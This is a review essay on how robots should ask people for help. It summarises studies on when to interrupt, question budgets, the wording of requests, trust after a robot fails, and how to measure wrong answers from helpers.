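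These results come from a game that paid players a few dollars and lasted less than an hour. Players could ignore a cartoon robot without social consequences, and the game was too short to show annoyance that builds up over months. The software also had exact information on how busy each player was, and only one person was in the building at a time. Nanavati and colleagues expect the parameters to differ in real buildings.

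The definition of frequency also limits what designers can learn from the experiment. Frequency is measured per encounter, not per hour, so a robot that asks at every encounter has the same frequency whether it meets someone once a day or 20 times in half an hour. The experiment tested only encounters in quick succession. The section "Wording the request and keeping trust" covers whether people prefer the same number of questions spread out or bunched together.

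### Waiting for a good moment

Outside a game, a robot has to judge from its sensors how busy someone is. Interruptibility is how open a person is to an interruption at a given moment. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot benefits from estimating it. The 42 participants built wooden structures under a time limit, with breaks in between. A robot repeatedly came in, asked for help with its own building task and waited up to two minutes for a response.

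The robot interrupted a third of the participants at random moments. For another third, software chose the moment from camera images, using the person's gaze, posture and nearby objects such as phones and books. For the rest, a hidden person watching the robot's video feed chose it. The delays in the table are for visits that began while the participant was building. The last row combines two five-point questions about whether the robot interrupted at a good time and whether it took the participant's workload into account.

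| | Random | Software | Hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that interrupted a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per participant (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay before the participant began to help (median) | 48.2 s | 21.0 s | 12.4 s |
| Timing and considerateness, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Participants clearly thought better of a robot that timed its requests. The evidence that they also helped it more readily is firm only when a hidden person chose the timing. When software chose it, the number of ignored requests did not drop significantly, and the reduction in delay was just short of statistical significance.

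Better timing did not increase the total number of tasks participants completed, counting both their own and the robot's. They seem to have protected their own work by ignoring the robot when they were busy. Banerjee and colleagues had expected this from earlier research on physical tasks, which stay in view during an interruption. Other studies have found that badly timed interruptions on a computer screen slow people down, so the result may not apply to office workers at their desks.

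Good timing also required the robot to wait longer. When the participant was building, it watched for an average of 176 seconds before approaching if the hidden person chose the moment, compared with 17 seconds in the random condition. Banerjee and colleagues do not count this as lost time, because a robot could look for someone else in the meantime. If a robot has nobody else to ask, waiting more than two and a half minutes to save about 36 seconds of delay is not worthwhile, unless the aim is to be considerate.

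There may be no single right moment for a robot to detect. Two people with the same instructions took turns as the hidden judge of when to send the robot in. One never interrupted a build, while the other often sent the robot in just as a participant was finishing.

### Asking only when the answer will help

People also consider whether a question is worth answering. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people used coloured paper shapes to teach a humanoid robot simple concepts, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle on top of a square. In one session the robot asked nothing. In the others it asked for a particular example after every example the teacher labelled, only under set conditions, or only when the teacher invited questions.

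When the robot asked no questions, only six of the 24 teachers got the concept across exactly. All three versions of the robot that asked questions learned better, with no significant difference between them. Teachers rated these sessions as more enjoyable, but they felt less in control when the robot asked at every turn, and some complained of being bombarded. Given a choice between the two versions that asked less often, two-thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves, although teachers sometimes forgot to.

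People answered a larger share of the questions from the robot that asked constantly than from the more restrained ones, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. One likely reason is that more of the restrained robots' questions were uninformative. The robot could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time, so it sometimes had to request a pointless intermediate example, and many teachers noticed. Teachers who had started out in control may also have been reluctant to give it up. The comparison is imperfect because each version of the robot learned a different concept and the silent version always came first. The participants had also come to teach, so answering questions was part of their main task, unlike responding to a robot that stops them in a corridor.

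Even informative questions can be tiring if they come in the wrong order. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* argues that questions chosen only to speed up the robot's learning can slow teachers down or cause them to make more errors, and proposes a strategy that also considers the flow of the questions. A limit based only on the number of questions would not account for these effects.

A robot can also learn from experience when help tends to be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied robots that explore tunnels while a remote operator supervises them. A simple rule alerts the operator when the robot has moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or has explored no new ground in 10 seconds. Their system learned from 134 simulated missions how much ground a robot tends to cover after an operator steps in, and how much it covers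 alone. It alerts the operator when the robot is likely to make progress with help but unlikely to make progress without it. Jiang and colleagues report that operators had a lower workload with this system than with the simple rule, and that it benefited novices without disadvantaging experts.

Their measure of usefulness has a weakness, because a robot that makes progress after an intervention might have done so anyway. The training also rewards an alert that nobody answers, provided the robot stays stuck. This makes sense when an operator is on duty and ought to know about the problem, but it would encourage a robot that relies on passers-by to ask people who never respond.

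### Negotiating who does what

In the studies so far, a person either accepts or refuses the robot's request. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a system that also lets the two negotiate. MICoBot decides which steps of a household task the robot should do and which it should ask the person to do, and either side can propose a different split.

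For each step, the system compares the robot's expected time, including time lost to failures, with a weighted time for the person. The weighted time is the person's time multiplied by ten and divided by the estimated probability that they will agree to help. Suppose a step takes a person six seconds and the robot 100. If the person is 80% likely to agree, their weighted time is 75 seconds, so the robot asks. If the probability falls to 50%, the weighted time rises to 120 seconds and the robot does the step itself. A language model estimates the probability from the conversation. In one trial, the estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals and recovered to 0.8 once the person had started to help.

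Yu and colleagues tested MICoBot with 18 people, who could do their own work during the trials. Each person also worked with a robot that relied on a language model alone and had no data on which steps it could manage. MICoBot completed the whole task in 78% of trials, compared with 28% for the other robot. It made 2.9 requests per trial, compared with 0.9, and took up an average of 94 seconds of the person's time, compared with 23. People still rated it higher for asking for a suitable amount of help, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.6. A robot can therefore ask too little as well as too much, at least when it then fails at the task. It is unclear whether people gave MICoBot the higher rating because of how often it asked or because the requests led to more success.

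People accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and 86% after negotiation. *All User Study Dialog Transcripts*, published by the same group, RobIn Lab, shows that some of the initial refusals had little to do with willingness. One person, when asked to put the wheels on a toy car, said they could do it if the robot first fetched the drill, and the researchers labelled this answer a rejection. Others refused outright but agreed after the robot explained that it could not do the step. In two trials, the robot made unnecessary requests, asking people to attach wheels they had already attached.

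Estimating how willing the person was to help made little difference in simulation. MICoBot succeeded in 51 of 80 trials with the estimate and 50 of 80 without it, although the simulated person did slightly fewer of the steps when the system used it. Most of the gain with real people probably came from knowing what the robot could not do and being able to discuss it.

### Frequency and trust

There is little evidence on whether frequent requests reduce trust. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tested a robot guide dog's spoken explanations rather than help requests. Its 12 participants, ten of them sighted and wearing eye masks, followed the robot along a hallway while it described obstacles and upcoming turns. They rated their trust at 3.81 out of 5 when it spoke every three seconds and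 3.49 when it spoke every two. The difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The faster version also drew on more camera images, so Young and colleagues could not isolate the effect of frequency. Sighted participants found the faster version's comments excessive, while the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. People who depend on the robot's messages may want more of them than a test with sighted volunteers suggests. None of the messages required an answer, so the study offers little evidence about the burden of questions.

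### Setting a question budget

A question budget limits how many requests a robot makes, whom it asks and when. The steps below use an invented office robot and the averages from Nanavati and colleagues' model, where a real project would need measurements.

1. Work out how many answers the robot needs. If it makes 50 decisions a day and its ask rate is 20%, it needs ten answers. The designer can measure the ask rate on recorded cases at several values of the miss rate ε.

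2. Count how often the robot meets people and how busy they are. Suppose that it has 48 encounters a day with 12 colleagues, 16 at each of the game's three levels of busyness.

3. Put a price on requests. Suppose that an answer saves the robot 20 minutes and takes a colleague one minute, that merely hearing a request takes 12 seconds, and that the office values a minute of a person's time at ten of the robot's, as MICoBot does. With a probability of help p, the gain is 20p minutes and the cost is 10p + 2. A request is worth making if p is above 20%.

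4. Use the best moments first. If the robot asks at all 16 encounters during breaks, where 49% of requests succeed, it gets about eight answers. Seven requests at medium busyness, at 31%, bring in two more. At high busyness the rate would be about 13%, below the break-even point, so the robot walks past. It gets its ten answers with 23 requests. If it ignored busyness, it would need about 35, and the number of unsuccessful requests would rise from 13 to 25.

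5. Set a limit for each person. Two requests a day to each of the 12 colleagues would allow 24, just enough for this plan. Refused and ignored requests count towards the limit too.

6. Decide what happens when the budget runs out. Acting on its best guess would void the success guarantee, so the robot has to wait, stop or contact a paid operator ("Planning for late and missing answers"). If this happens often, the designer needs a better planner or has to accept a higher ε.

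7. Recalculate the budget from real responses once the novelty has worn off. Acceptance among busy people deserves a separate count, since that is where the game showed frequent requests doing harm.

The fourth step works only if the question can wait until someone is on a break. A robot blocking a lift has to ask whoever is there, so its designer should keep part of the budget for urgent requests.

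## Wording the request and keeping trust

Wording matters more when a robot can make only a limited number of requests. A request can fail because the listener doesn't understand what the robot needs, or because they understand but resent being asked. Wording that solves one problem can make the other worse. People may also like a robot more for the way it asks while thinking less of its abilities.

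### Politeness and reasons

Politeness theory, from linguistics, treats a request as an imposition that the speaker can soften. A robot at a lift could give a bare order ("Press the button") or hint ("I can't get to the third floor"). It could also make the listener feel good ("You know this building well, could you press the button for me?") or play down the imposition ("Would you mind pressing the button?"). In *Help Me Please*, Srinivasan and Takayama (2016) compared such strategies for robots. People were more willing to help a robot that asked politely, and requests that made the listener feel good worked best.

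A robot's request can seem rude even when it includes "please". Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, put 24 people in a virtual street with a delivery robot that needed them to step aside, press the button at a crossing or push it free. Each person met every situation three times, once with a spoken request, once with a sad face on the robot and once with a game projected on the ground. All the spoken requests contained "please", as in "Please push me out of this spot", but sixteen participants commented on their rudeness, and two exclaimed "How rude!" as soon as they heard one. Seven felt obliged to help. The synthetic voice and the lack of thanks may have contributed to the impression of rudeness. Five participants said they felt neutral or unhappy because the robot did not respond after they helped it.

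Evidence from real passers-by is more limited. Alarifi and colleagues compared friendly, polite and indirect phrasings and found no significant difference, but with about 15 people for each, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of around 50 percentage points. A designer would need about 390 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 42% to 52%.

Giving a reason makes a request longer but tells the listener why the robot needs them. In *Needy robots*, Budde, Backhaus and colleagues (2018) proposed that a request should explain the situation and state exactly how to help. The robot in the virtual street did both, for example by adding "I can't reach it" when it asked someone to press the crossing button. Of the 24 participants, 21 found the spoken requests clear. Every spoken request included a reason, so the experiment cannot show how much the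 reason contributed. MICoBot provides a little more evidence, because it reversed some refusals by explaining what it could not do.

### Urgency and the size of the favour

None of these experiments varied urgency on its own. The delivery robot mentioned it only when someone was in its way, saying "I am going to be late". Participants' average willingness to step aside was 5.17 out of 7, the same as for pressing the crossing button, where the robot's reason was a physical limit. The two favours are too different for this to show that urgency has no effect. One participant felt that the robot was blaming them for being in its way, and any reason that puts the robot's schedule before the listener's carries this risk. Designers would be wise to save claims of urgency for real deadlines, because people who are told that every request is urgent will probably stop believing it.

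People are less willing to help with larger favours, as Srinivasan and Takayama's work also suggests. When the robot in the virtual street asked aloud for a push, willingness fell to 4.29, and both people who refused a spoken request cited the physical effort. These results concern the actual size of the favour and don't show whether people help more when a robot states the size, for example by promising that the job will take ten seconds. Stating the size would probably help most when a favour looks harder than it is.

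A request for help can also serve as an instruction. In *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016), 38 people built Lego models with a robot that repeatedly got lost or stuck and asked for a push. Six of them said afterwards that the robot could have told them more precisely how to help, and two of those six wanted to know distances. "Please push me back about a metre" would tell a person what to do and when to stop.

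### Admitting a limit

*Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (Cameron, Loh and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest experiment on wording covered here. Each of 364 people watched one of four 90-second videos in which a robot guided a visitor to a laboratory and needed the visitor to operate the lift. In one version the robot mentioned its limits: "Please press the down button; I can't quite reach the buttons". In another it stated its intention: "Please press the down button to call the lift". A third version included both kinds of statement, and the fourth included neither.

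Viewers liked the robot more when it mentioned its limits (3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.24, d = 0.77), and they found its requests much clearer (d = 1.22). Stating the intention raised liking only slightly (d = 0.28) and, when the robot did not also mention its limits, made the requests a little less clear. Neither kind of statement significantly changed trust.

Despite the paper's title, nobody in the experiment assisted a robot. Viewers rated how willing they would be to use it, and mentioning its limits raised that rating from 4.26 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale. Besides admitting a weakness, the robot introduced itself as the visitor's tour guide and said that it was a good thing they were there to press the button. Cameron and colleagues attribute the greater willingness to liking rather than clarity, which suggests that friendliness accounted for much of the effect. A designer can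 reasonably copy the whole wording, but the results don't show that a bare "I can't reach" would have the same effect.

### Sad faces and games

A robot can also appeal to sympathy or a sense of fun. In the virtual street, the sad robot said nothing and relied on an animated face. The playful one turned each favour into part of a classic arcade game. For instance, someone who pushed the stuck robot helped a projected Pac-Man chase ghosts. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

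| | Spoken request | Sad face | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the request | 6.31 | 4.38 | 4.41 |
| Politeness | 4.13 | 4.96 | 5.54 |
| Willingness to help, all situations | 4.89 | 5.30 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to push the stuck robot | 4.29 | 4.96 | 5.67 |
| Liking | 3.21 | 4.17 | 4.25 |
| Competence | 4.31 | 3.71 | 4.79 |

The spoken request was by far the clearest but received the lowest ratings for politeness, liking and willingness to help. Across all situations, only the difference in willingness between the game and the spoken request was significant. For the stuck robot, which took the most effort to help, the game also did significantly better than the sad face.

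These differences were not reflected in how often people helped. They refused only seven of the 216 requests: two spoken requests, three with the sad face and two with the game. People who have come to a laboratory to meet a robot will nearly always help it, so a better request could hardly raise the success rate. Each appeal also used a different medium (a voice, a face or a projection), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the appeal from that of the medium. A warmer spoken request might have closed much of the gap.

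Seven participants sometimes misunderstood the game, and two of them mistook the projection for an advertisement. Eight complained of extra effort, partly because the crossing game made them press a button repeatedly, while a real crossing needs only one press. One expected the novelty to wear off, but the experiment was too short to test this.

The sad face created sympathy, but three people felt that the robot was manipulating them. Less obvious techniques raise similar doubts. In the field experiment in *A Machiavellian robot in the wild*, passers-by helped a robot for longer when it adapted to their culture than when its behaviour did not match their culture. The paper calls this ethically questionable because the robot can adapt without the person knowing. *Do We Need Needy Robots?* questions whether human-like appeals add anything when people help robots in public, and calls for more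 research into people's existing motives for helping.

### Speech, text and yes/no questions

Speech can reach someone who isn't looking at the robot, but it may fail on a noisy street or with people who wear headphones, as six participants in the virtual street pointed out. In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019) asked 64 people how a robot should signal that something was wrong. An audio message got the most votes (29), ahead of facial expressions (14) and a message on the screen (10). Five of the 32 participants whose robot had a face said they had not noticed its expressions.

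A robot with a screen can speak and show the same words, as the one in the Lego experiment did. Designers have less evidence to guide them when they combine more signals. *Communicating Robotic Help Requests* notes that a robot's body, voice, words, face, lights and movement can all affect the outcome, but that much less is known about how they interact.

The form of the answer matters too. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robots that search for one particular object among several similar ones. If someone asks for a cabinet in a house with many, the robot usually explores until it has found five candidates. A language model lists their features, and the software picks a feature that only some of them have, such as a television on top. The robot asks whether the right cabinet has this feature, discards the candidates that don't fit the answer, and repeats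 this until one is left.

Kwon and colleagues compared these yes/no questions with open ones, such as "What colour is the cabinet?", in an online study with 20 people. Participants saw a picture of the target object and answered by clicking "yes", "no" or "don't know" or by typing. All 20 found the yes/no questions more comfortable overall, and they preferred them in 96 of 100 paired trials. The median time per answer was 2.7 seconds with buttons and 9.3 seconds with typing.

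The comparison favoured the buttons in two ways. First, each person answered 13 yes/no questions but 27 open ones, because Kwon and colleagues kept the number of questions each method had needed. Some of the preference may therefore be for fewer questions, although this would not explain why each answer was faster. Second, people had to type their answers to the open questions, which is slow, and they might have minded these questions less if they could have spoken. The participants were colleagues and acquaintances in their twenties and thirties, and may have been more comfortable with an app than many household robot users would be.

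The study also exposed a weakness in tests that use simulated users. A model playing the user answered open questions with whole paragraphs, but 89% of real answers had three words or fewer. A robot that depends on long descriptions would get much less information from real people than from simulated users.

Yes/no questions are the more comfortable format, but they are also more sensitive to wrong answers. In simulated searches, the yes/no system found the right object in 23.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a version that asked open questions about every candidate. When Kwon and colleagues reversed each yes/no answer with a probability of 20%, the success rate fell to 17.1%. Similar errors in the open answers lowered that version's success rate only to 16.9%, so the yes/no system lost almost all of its advantage. A wrong "yes" or "no" can permanently eliminate the target, whereas a longer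 answer with one wrong detail still contains some correct ones.

Replacing 20% of the answers with "I don't know" did much less damage. The success rate fell to 21.2%, and the average number of questions rose from 2.2 to 2.8. This is a good reason to offer a "don't know" button, provided that unsure people use it instead of guessing. "Measuring and reducing wrong or ambiguous answers" covers how often people answer wrongly and how wording affects this.

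Yes/no questions also depend on the robot considering the right option. In 436 of the 831 simulated searches, just over half, the robot failed because the target was not among its candidates. Sometimes a "no" revealed the problem and the robot went back to exploring. A designer could also add a "none of these" button or end with one open question, so that the person can mention something the robot has not seen.

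### One long wait or several short ones

A robot that needs three answers can ask each question as it arises or ask them all together. Kwon and colleagues compared these approaches with 20 people, some of whom may also have taken part in the first study. In one session, participants waited about 165 seconds and then answered three questions about five seconds apart. In the other, they waited about a minute before each question. The total wait was almost the same, and participants could do other work until they heard a notification.

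Fourteen of the 20 people preferred the single long wait followed by all the questions. This agrees with earlier research on how interruptions disrupt people, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if people had no preference in general. Answers were slightly faster when the questions came together (a median of 5.3 seconds, compared with 6.3), but eight of the 20 people were not faster.

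The study used a simulated search, so the robot lost nothing by waiting to ask. A real robot that saves up its questions may search longer because it lacks answers that would have helped. Saving up questions makes the most sense when the robot has other useful work to do while it waits, and the least when the first answer determines what it should ask next.

### What trust means and how researchers measure it

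Trust in a robot is a person's attitude that it will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers often separate cognitive trust, based on evidence that the robot is competent and reliable, from affective trust, based on an emotional bond. Liking a robot is different from both, because someone can enjoy its company without relying on it to carry a glass.

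| What researchers measure | Typical method |
|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | Ratings of words such as "capable" and "reliable", or of how far one can count on the robot to do its job |
| Affective trust | Ratings of words such as "honest" and "loyal" |
| Liking | The likeability part of the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of scales for rating robots |
| Reliance | Whether people follow the robot's advice or leave a task to it |

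The result in the last row can differ from those in the others. Morales and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy but still followed its instructions. In another, people followed a guide robot in a simulated emergency even though it had already led them the wrong way. The experiments on help requests described here rely mainly on questionnaires, so they are better evidence of people's opinions of a robot than of what people would let it do.

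Helping a robot doesn't show how much a person trusts it either. A person may free a stuck robot because they trust it to finish its delivery, or because they have concluded it can't manage without them.

### Whether asking lowers trust

A help request shows that the robot can't do something, which could make it seem less competent. It also shows that the robot recognises its limits, which could make people more confident in what it does without asking. To learn which effect is stronger, researchers would need to compare a robot that asks for help with one that meets the same obstacle and gives up or struggles on alone. The experiments here instead compare different ways of asking, or periods with and without faults.

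The clearest sign of lost trust comes from the sad robot. People liked it more than the speaking robot but rated it as significantly less competent. Six participants questioned its capability, and one compared it to a baby and called it useless. Its average cognitive trust score was 3.59, compared with 3.86 for the spoken request and 4.19 for the game. Only its difference from the game was significant, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the sad robot or the spoken request scored lowest. Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch advise against making a robot look helpless. The playful robot needed the same help but was rated the most competent, partly because some participants thought it had prepared for such problems. The impression of incompetence therefore depends at least partly on how the robot asks.

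Cameron and colleagues found that viewers liked the robot more when it mentioned its limits, but their trust in its abilities neither rose nor fell. With 364 viewers, the study would probably have detected anything more than a small effect on trust, so it gives little support to the idea that honesty about limits builds trust. However, the robot did everything else correctly, which they suggest may have kept trust high in all four videos. Admitting a limit might have a different effect if the robot had just made a mistake.

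Obame Obiang's (2022) bachelor's thesis, *The effects of an agent asking for help on a human's trustworthiness*, tested the effect of asking more often. In it, 28 people played a rescue game with a software partner. For eight of them, the partner also asked for advice and help that it didn't need. The thesis measured how trustworthy the players were as teammates, not how much they trusted the software, and found no significant difference. With only eight people in one group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

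Studies with adults may not apply to children, who could see a robot more as a friend than as a faulty machine when it needs them. In *Can You Help Me?*, Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask how requests for help influence the connection between child and robot.

### Asking after a failure

Robots often need help just after something has gone wrong. Bajones and colleagues studied this with 19 pairs of people, who built Lego models while a robot, steered by a hidden operator, carried instructions and bricks between them. The robot worked normally in the first and last phases, but in the middle phase every second movement ended in a fault. After each fault, the robot said what was wrong and what to do, for example "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle."

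The participants helped after all 112 requests, though one pair did so only after the experimenter returned and told them to follow the robot's instructions. Everyone was being paid and needed the robot to finish the task, so the result applies to willing users and is weak evidence of how strangers would respond. The person who had last given the robot a command helped in 90% of cases and the person closest to it in 79% (these were often the same person). When several people are present, a robot could therefore first ask whoever last gave it a command.

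The table shows the average ratings in each phase. In some pairs both people had the same role, while in others one directed and the other built. Intelligence and liking are out of 5, and the robot's contribution to the task is out of 7.

| | Before the faults | During the faults | After the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence, same role | 3.77 | 3.43 | 3.83 |
| Perceived intelligence, different roles | 3.69 | 3.28 | 3.82 |
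| Liking, same role | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| Liking, different roles | 4.10 | 3.87 | 4.29 |
| Robot's contribution, same role | 5.10 | 4.05 | 5.55 |
| Robot's contribution, different roles | 4.72 | 3.78 | 4.67 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, and Bajones and colleagues conclude that faults which users can fix do not heavily damage their view of the robot. But perceived intelligence fell by roughly half a standard deviation in both groups, and a study of this size can easily fail to confirm a drop that large. The ratings recovered as soon as the faults stopped, which is more encouraging. Since every fault came with a request, we cannot tell from the study whether asking reduced the damage or added to it. The repeated requests soon became annoying, which could have lowered the ratings even if each one was well worded.

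People seem less willing to help a robot after it fails in more alarming ways. In Morales and colleagues' experiment, a large two-armed robot packed groceries for each of the 64 participants. It failed twice to pick up a cereal box and needed the participant to move the box into its grip. It did not ask aloud, but the experimenter had said beforehand that participants could help. For half of them, this was the robot's first failure. The others had already seen it throw a foam potato towards them or swing its arm close to them, and then crush a bag of crisps or push the grocery bag off the table.

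Of the 32 people who had seen the robot fail earlier, 19 helped (59%), compared with 26 of the 32 who had not (81%). The difference is just significant in the one-sided test that Morales and colleagues used (p = 0.0497). A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that failures make people more helpful, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The evidence on severity is weaker. Twelve of the 16 people who had seen the robot crush the crisps helped, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen it push the bag off the table, but this difference was not significant.

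Severity did affect some aspects of trust. People who saw the bag fall rated the robot less predictable (5.4 out of 10) than those who saw the crisps crushed (6.4), and felt less able to count on it to do its job. The two groups did not differ significantly when asked directly how much they trusted the robot overall. A designer who asks only that general question could miss a loss of confidence in the robot's competence.

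Differences between the two experiments could explain their different helping rates. The Lego robot's faults were harmless, it explained each one, and its users could not finish without it. The grocery robot frightened people and then needed them to reach into its workspace. One participant said they were wary of coming within reach of its arms and ready to dodge more projectiles. But only 17 of the 64 participants said the failures discouraged them from helping, and 11 of those helped anyway.

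This suggests that after a frightening failure, a robot should first give people a reason to feel safe, for example by moving its arms away and stopping. Eleven participants suggested an apology. The experiment didn't test whether apologising would bring more help, and a person who has just dodged a flying object may reasonably want more than an apology before coming closer. The robot may do better to send its next request to a remote operator, who can help without coming within reach of its arms.

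## Measuring and reducing wrong or ambiguous answers

Clear wording makes wrong answers less likely but does not prevent them. In Nanavati and colleagues' office game, players helped wrongly or by mistake in 4.1% of cases. To assess a success guarantee, a designer needs the helper error rate η, the proportion of answers to the robot's actual questions that are wrong. Most of the studies described so far measured whether people help, not whether their answers are right, so a designer will usually have to measure η on site.

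### How answers go wrong

People give wrong or unusable answers for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A person means the left drawer but presses the button for the right one | Larger buttons, a chance to undo |
| Too little to see | An operator can't tell from a dark image whether a door is open | A better image, or a helper on the spot |
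| Misread question | The robot asks about the gap on its left, and the person thinks of the doorway ahead | Plainer words, a marked picture |
| Ambiguous reply | "It's over there" | A camera that reads gestures, a follow-up question |
| Outdated reply | A person says the lift is free, but someone gets in before the robot moves | A time limit on each answer |
| No settled wish | A person who doesn't mind which mug they get names one at random | A "no preference" button |

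If a log records only that an answer was wrong, and not why, a designer has little basis for choosing a fix. Larger buttons, for example, don't help an operator who can't see the door.

Several of these failures appear in *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), an early study of a robot that asked its driver questions. Fong and colleagues watched and interviewed eight people as they steered the robot around a cluttered laboratory with a handheld computer. Some users rushed to find the system's limits, answered with little thought and made frequent errors. When the robot asked "Can I drive through?", it sent a camera image to show what it was asking about, but one user needed more information about where it was driving. Fong and colleagues suggest marking the obstacle or the intended route on the image. Another user assumed that each new command cancelled the old questions,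 and couldn't understand why the robot didn't obey him. The study does not count the errors.

It also found that some users chose answers to avoid further interruptions, a problem that the table leaves out. The researchers simulated a rise in temperature, and the robot stopped and asked how high its safety limit should be. Two users set the limit as high as they could so that the robot would not interrupt them again, while a third raised it only slightly. The first two understood the question and meant what they answered. The robot also repeated one question whenever its battery voltage dipped, which annoyed people, and Fong and colleagues warn that annoyed users may give less thought to their answers. Limiting how often a robot asks may therefore improve the answers as well as protect people's goodwill.

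People often give ambiguous directions. Liang and colleagues analysed the 68 interactions in which strangers directed their robot and found that in 47 of them (69%), the words were ambiguous without an accompanying gesture. One person pointed and said only "Yeah, that way". Another referred to "the tables" in a room with several groups of tables, so the robot needed the pointing to identify which tables the person meant. A robot that processed only speech would have misunderstood many of these people or had to ask again, however well they knew the building.

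Liang and colleagues did not check whether the directions were correct, because they wanted to learn how people give directions, not how well they know a building. Their figures therefore cannot be used to estimate η. The 69% failure rate applies to a robot without a camera or software that can interpret gestures, and better equipment could lower it even if people said the same things.

### Facts, wishes and second thoughts

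If a robot asks whether a door is locked, someone can check the answer by trying the handle. The same goes for the answer in the school bus incident covered under "Checking an answer before acting on it". But if the robot asks which mug a person wants, someone can check the answer only against that person's own later or more considered judgement.

A designer has to decide in advance which of a person's judgements will determine whether an answer was wrong. The robot could hold up the blue mug and ask for confirmation before it pours the coffee, or someone could ask the person at the end of the day whether the robot brought what they wanted. The first method will catch most slips. The second gives people time to reflect, but it counts a change of mind as an error and misses cases when someone politely drinks from the wrong mug.

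Another method is to ask the same question twice, some days apart. Suppose there are two options, the person's wish stays the same, and each answer is wrong with probability η, independently of the other. The two answers then disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). If 10% of pairs disagree, η is about 5.3%.

The weak point of this method is its assumption that answers are independent. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) models a robot that asks office workers where it is, and assumes that a person who is asked again will repeat the same answer. A robot can average the varying readings of a noisy sensor, but someone who has confused two corridors will probably confuse them again. If people behave like this, repeated questions will miss most of their errors. Repetition can also create disagreement, because some people take a second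 question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. One of Fong and colleagues' users thought the robot would keep asking until they gave in, and young children often change their answers when an adult repeats a question.

Robots can avoid these problems with factual answers by checking them against the world, but they don't always do so. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes a robot that accompanies visitors to meetings and estimates its position from wireless signals. When the estimate is too uncertain, the robot asks the visitor where they are. Under the rules in the paper, it then replaces its recorded location with the visitor's answer and marks the problem as solved. This will often work, because even a visitor who is new to the building can usually read a door label. But if the visitor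 misreads the label, the robot sets off with the wrong location recorded and the problem marked as solved.

### What the helper knows

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the result of a request depends on the helper's knowledge. In an online game, 62 "speakers" wrote requests on a robot's behalf and 178 "listeners" tried to carry them out. The listeners drove a robot to a hidden goal, connected two robot parts, fetched an object from somewhere in a building, or found a broken robot and repaired it. Some had reference information on their screens, such as the names of parts or the functions of keys, and others did the same task without it. The speakers knew what information a listener might lack, but listeners could not ask for clarification.

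Listeners with the reference information succeeded in 76.2% of 365 trials, compared with 47.9% of 937 trials for those without it. Part of this gap arose because the two groups did not receive exactly the same requests. On the 321 requests that both groups received, the rates were about 77% and 60%.

A listener could fail by running out of time or moves, so the failure rates are not estimates of η. The game also gave listeners up to four attempts at connecting the parts, whereas a real robot may act on the first answer it gets.

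The size of the gap between the groups depended on the task. In the object search, each room's name appeared as soon as a listener entered it, so listeners could find some of the missing information themselves, and the gap was not significant. In the task with two parts, the parts had invented names such as "Vornak", which listeners without labels could not look up. The table shows how often listeners succeeded at this task with different kinds of request.

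| How the request identified the parts | Number of requests | Listeners with labels | Listeners without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

Speakers who described colours and shapes may also have written clearer requests in other ways, so the descriptions may not have caused the whole difference in the table. But the 7% success rate leaves little doubt that an unexplained name is nearly useless to someone who has never heard it. Ekpo and colleagues recommend that requests prioritise information that people cannot easily find while doing the task.

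The gap also remained when language models wrote the requests. Ekpo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write 24 requests and tested them with 70 listeners. Success rates were 73.9% with the reference information and 57.5% without it. In all four tasks, listeners without the information did better with these requests than earlier listeners did with human-written ones. But the researchers collected the two sets of results separately, so differences in participants or procedure may explain part of the improvement. They also did not test whether a model writes better requests when told who will read them.

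Whether a request works can depend on who hears it. For each of eight game scenes, Ekpo and colleagues used two rules to select a request from those that people had written. The first rule considered only the task information in the request. The requests it selected succeeded 87.5% of the time with informed listeners and 25% with uninformed ones. The second rule used a model of what helps listeners in general, and its selections succeeded 62.5% of the time with both groups. At these rates, the first rule does better overall only if more than 60% of a robot's helpers are informed. Eight scenes are too few to make that threshold reliable, but the calculation shows why a designer needs to know who will be answering.

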